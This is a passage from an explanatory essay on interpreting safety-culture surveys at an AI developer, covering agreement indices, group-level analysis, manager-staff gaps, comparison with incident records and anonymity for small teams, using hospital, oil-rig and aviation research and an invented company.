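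The agreement index also depends on how random answers are assumed to be distributed. *Developing measures to assess constructs from the Inner Setting domain*, a study of clinics, found agreement of 0.73 to 0.91 on seven scales when it assumed that random answers would spread evenly, but 0.53 to 0.76 for the same answers when it assumed that random ones would lean slightly to one side. A company should therefore use the index to find groups that need a closer look, not to certify that a group agrees.

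### What the injury research implies

Research on injuries gives some support to reading results by group. Keiser and Payne cite correlations with injuries of −.16 for individual perceptions and −.29 for organisations, both from a meta-analysis by Beus, Payne and colleagues (2010), *Safety Climate and Injuries*. The meta-analysis used "organizational" for any group, from a work group to a whole organisation, so the stronger correlation doesn't show that a company-wide average is best.

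Both figures relate climate to injuries that happened before the survey. For injuries after the survey, the correlation with group climate was −.24. Climate and injuries probably affect each other, since an injury can change how people see their workplace. In the invented company, the evaluators' low score may reflect a recent dispute over a release as well as being a warning about the next one.

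The difference between −.16 and −.29 is also uncertain. The individual figure comes from 16,011 people, but the group figure comes from only 251 groups. Injuries are rare, so most individuals have none to report. Group totals vary more, and this alone could make the group correlation stronger. In their later work on the 30-item scale, Beus and colleagues found that the link between climate and past incidents was 1.85 times as strong for workgroups as for individuals, but the difference was not statistically significant.

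One reason to analyze results by group is that people learn what matters at work mainly from their immediate supervisor and colleagues, and supervisors in the same company can differ. Zohar and Luria (2005) argue that when goals such as safety and productivity compete, the practices people see are better evidence of true priorities than formal declarations. Those practices can be very different in two teams with the same written policy.

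An AI developer should therefore start with groups whose members work together and face the same decisions. Nobody has shown that such groups' scores predict AI incidents.

### Keep the borrowed scale and the new items apart

A company should report its Westrum average on its own, then give the answers to each new item on AI hazards, including the share of "don't know" answers. If it combines the two sets of items into one score, it could mistake a good information culture for control of its hazards. Suppose 45% of the invented company's staff answer "don't know" when asked whether someone independent has to approve a new model's safeguards before internal use. A combined score would hide this result, and any way of turning "don't know" into a number would be arbitrary.

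Combining items about culture with items about danger can also make a survey look better at detecting poor management than it is. The 2010 meta-analysis found that many safety climate scales included items about how risky the job was. Among individuals, these items correlated −.23 with past injuries, compared with −.16 for climate overall. Dangerous jobs injure more people even where managers take safety seriously, so these items strengthen a scale's correlation with injuries without measuring management. At an AI developer, an item about how dangerous the models are would lower the evaluators' score simply because they work with dangerous abilities.

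### Compare leaders with staff

Managers usually see the results first, and they may dismiss a low score because it doesn't match their own experience. Suppose the 40 managers who responded at the invented company average 6.5, while the other respondents average 5.7. Executives who mostly talk to these managers could easily think the evaluators are exaggerating.

University laboratories showed a similar gap between supervisors and junior researchers, but the surveys couldn't establish whose view was more accurate. Hospital research provides better evidence. *Patient Safety Climate in US hospitals* (Singer, Falwell and colleagues, 2008) surveyed 18,361 people at 92 hospitals. Frontline workers' answers indicated a poor safety climate 1.4 times as often as senior managers' answers did, a difference of 4.8 percentage points. That implies rates of roughly 17% and 12%.

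*Relationship of safety climate and safety performance in hospitals* (Singer, Lin and colleagues, 2009) compared survey answers from 91 hospitals with patient safety indicators based largely on Medicare records. Hospitals where frontline staff perceived a better safety climate had a lower risk of safety events, but senior managers' perceptions did not predict the risk. This may be because each hospital has few senior managers, which makes their average less precise. Even so, the result is a good reason not to let managers' confidence outweigh staff concerns.

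If there are enough responses, the company should compare managers with their own staff. Otherwise, if most managers work in product, the higher scores there would inflate the gap between managers and staff.

### Read the lowest items before the mean

Starting with the mean makes it easy to overlook problems in groups that score well. The invented company's research group averages 6.0, so nobody would think to investigate it. But it averages only 4.5 on the messengers item, the one most relevant to safety, and 6.3 on the other five. One engineer's good average can hide a single worrying answer in the same way.

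Real surveys have produced similar patterns. In *Safety climate in hospitals*, Glarcher, Kaiser and colleagues (2022) found an average score of 4.09 out of 5 among 713 nurses and midwives in Austria. Respondents gave the lowest scores to items on subjects such as leadership and the handling of adverse events, and left these items blank unusually often. Some may not have known the answer, and others may have been reluctant to give it. Either way, a company should list the share of blank answers beside each item's mean.

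*Perceived patient safety culture and its associated factors among clinical managers* surveyed 539 managers at four Chinese hospitals and reported an overall score of 72.5. A reader who looked only at that score would miss that just 40.5% of answers about whether the hospital responded to errors without punishment were positive.

Specific complaints can be urgent. Transocean, the owner of the Deepwater Horizon oil rig, commissioned a confidential survey of its workers shortly before the rig exploded in 2010. According to Harper's *Spotty Record on Oil Rig Safety* (2010), which quotes the New York Times, many workers feared reprisals if they reported mistakes or other problems, and some thought equipment was unreliable because drilling took priority over planned maintenance. These answers were a good reason to check the maintenance, even though they didn't predict the disaster, since workers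 on other rigs may have had the same complaints without an explosion.

### Treat unanimous confidence as a question

A company may mistake its survey results for proof that it is safe when nearly everyone gives the safest-sounding answer. At the University of Cincinnati, 96% of laboratory workers called their laboratory safe, but that answer was little help in judging how risky their work was.

Suppose 98% of the invented company's product group agree that their team would pause a training run if a safety alert remained unexplained. They may be right, but they may never have dealt with such an alert, or may think it obvious which answer the company wants. The company should ask when an alert last remained unexplained and what the team did. If that has never happened, the 98% reflects intentions that people haven't had to act on under pressure.

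High agreement adds little reassurance when the average is near the end of the scale, because respondents have little room to disagree. On a seven-point item with a mean of 6.8, the largest possible variance is (7 − 6.8) × (6.8 − 1) = 1.16, so the agreement index can't fall much below 0.71. Any set of answers with that mean would pass the usual cut-off.

### Set the answers beside records

People can sincerely give a wrong account of what their company does. Suppose 90% of the invented company's research group say they would pause a run over an unexplained alert, but the logs show 12 unexplained alerts in the past quarter and only three pauses. There may be a good explanation, for instance that nine of the alerts concerned harmless test runs. The incident reviews should show whether anyone gave that explanation at the time.

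Records of postponed releases also need context. If the company released eight models or major updates in a year and postponed none, perhaps none raised serious concerns. But if evaluators had objected in writing to five of those releases, the company needs to see how executives answered them. One postponement would be weak evidence of a good culture if executives had overruled four similar objections.

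Records are also incomplete, because people decide what to put in them. At the petrochemical company, workgroups' counts of safety incidents correlated .49 with the incidents the company had recorded in the six months before the survey, and the correlation for injuries was .25. A mismatch between survey and records may therefore mean that staff are too optimistic, that they remember badly, or that incidents go unreported. A rise in reported incidents after a survey may even be a good sign, as Edmondson's study of hospital departments suggests.

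In the 2010 meta-analysis, group climate predicted later injuries less well in studies that counted injuries over longer periods. That result comes from only 11 samples, but it makes sense to compare a survey with records from the surrounding months, especially at an AI developer that may reorganise its teams or release several models within a year.

Interviews can help explain a mismatch. In a 2010 safety culture assessment, Norway's national rail administration got different results from questionnaires and interviews. Rolfsen, in *Organisational and methodical results from a large scale assessment of safety culture*, argues that questionnaires alone are insufficient. An expert panel that reviewed Boeing for the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) examined seven surveys and more than 4,000 pages of documents, and held over 250 interviews, according to the FAA's February 2024 *Organization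 Designation Authorizations (ODA) for Transport Airplanes Expert Panel Review Report*.

The panel found a "disconnect" between Boeing's senior management and other staff on safety culture. It also found that Boeing measured how many employees had completed its safety training but not how competent they were. An AI developer could make the same mistake by counting completed incident reviews without checking whether anyone carried out their recommendations.

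### What small teams do to the results

Results for small teams are of limited use because their averages are imprecise. In a team of five, one person changing an answer from 6 to 2 lowers the team's mean by 0.8. In the invented company's product group, the same change lowers the mean by 0.02. If five answers have a mean of 5.0 and a variance of 1.0, the usual 95% confidence interval runs from about 3.8 to 6.2. This interval treats the five as a sample. If they are the whole team, the mean correctly describes their answers that day, but one bad week or one new colleague could change it a lot.

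The agreement index is no more reliable at this size. If five people choose at random from seven options, they will reach 0.70 about 7% of the time. A company with 60 such teams could expect about four to appear to share a view by chance. *Instrument for stress-related job analysis for hospital physicians* calculated agreement only for departments with at least five respondents, which is a low minimum for drawing conclusions about any one department.

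Small teams also make it hard to keep answers confidential. If a company reports that a team of five has a mean of 6.2 on the messengers item and an agreement index of 0.20, the only possible answers are four 7s and one 3. The manager may well guess who gave the 3, and therefore who reported that messengers are punished.

Withholding results for small teams isn't always enough, because readers can work them out by subtraction. The invented company's infrastructure group has 30 respondents and a mean of 5.5. If the company also publishes a mean of 5.8 for 26 of them, anyone can calculate that the other four average about 3.6. The company would have to withhold one of those two means as well.

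A minimum of ten respondents for any published figure would be a sensible starting point, although the right number depends on how easily colleagues can recognise each other's views. A minimum doesn't protect a unanimous group of any size, since an average of 1.0 reveals everyone's answer. Written comments need extra care because a detail about one model or meeting can identify the author.

Merging small teams makes their results more precise and protects their members' anonymity, but it can hide the problem the survey should reveal. The invented company's evaluators and safety researchers looked neutral when their results were combined, although the evaluators were afraid to report bad news. Teams that do similar work and face similar hazards are better to merge than teams that only report to the same executive. If no suitable partner exists, an outside interviewer can speak to the team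 and report only themes that several people raised. The company should settle these rules and tell staff about them before the survey opens, because people who fear that a manager will recognise their answers may answer less candidly.
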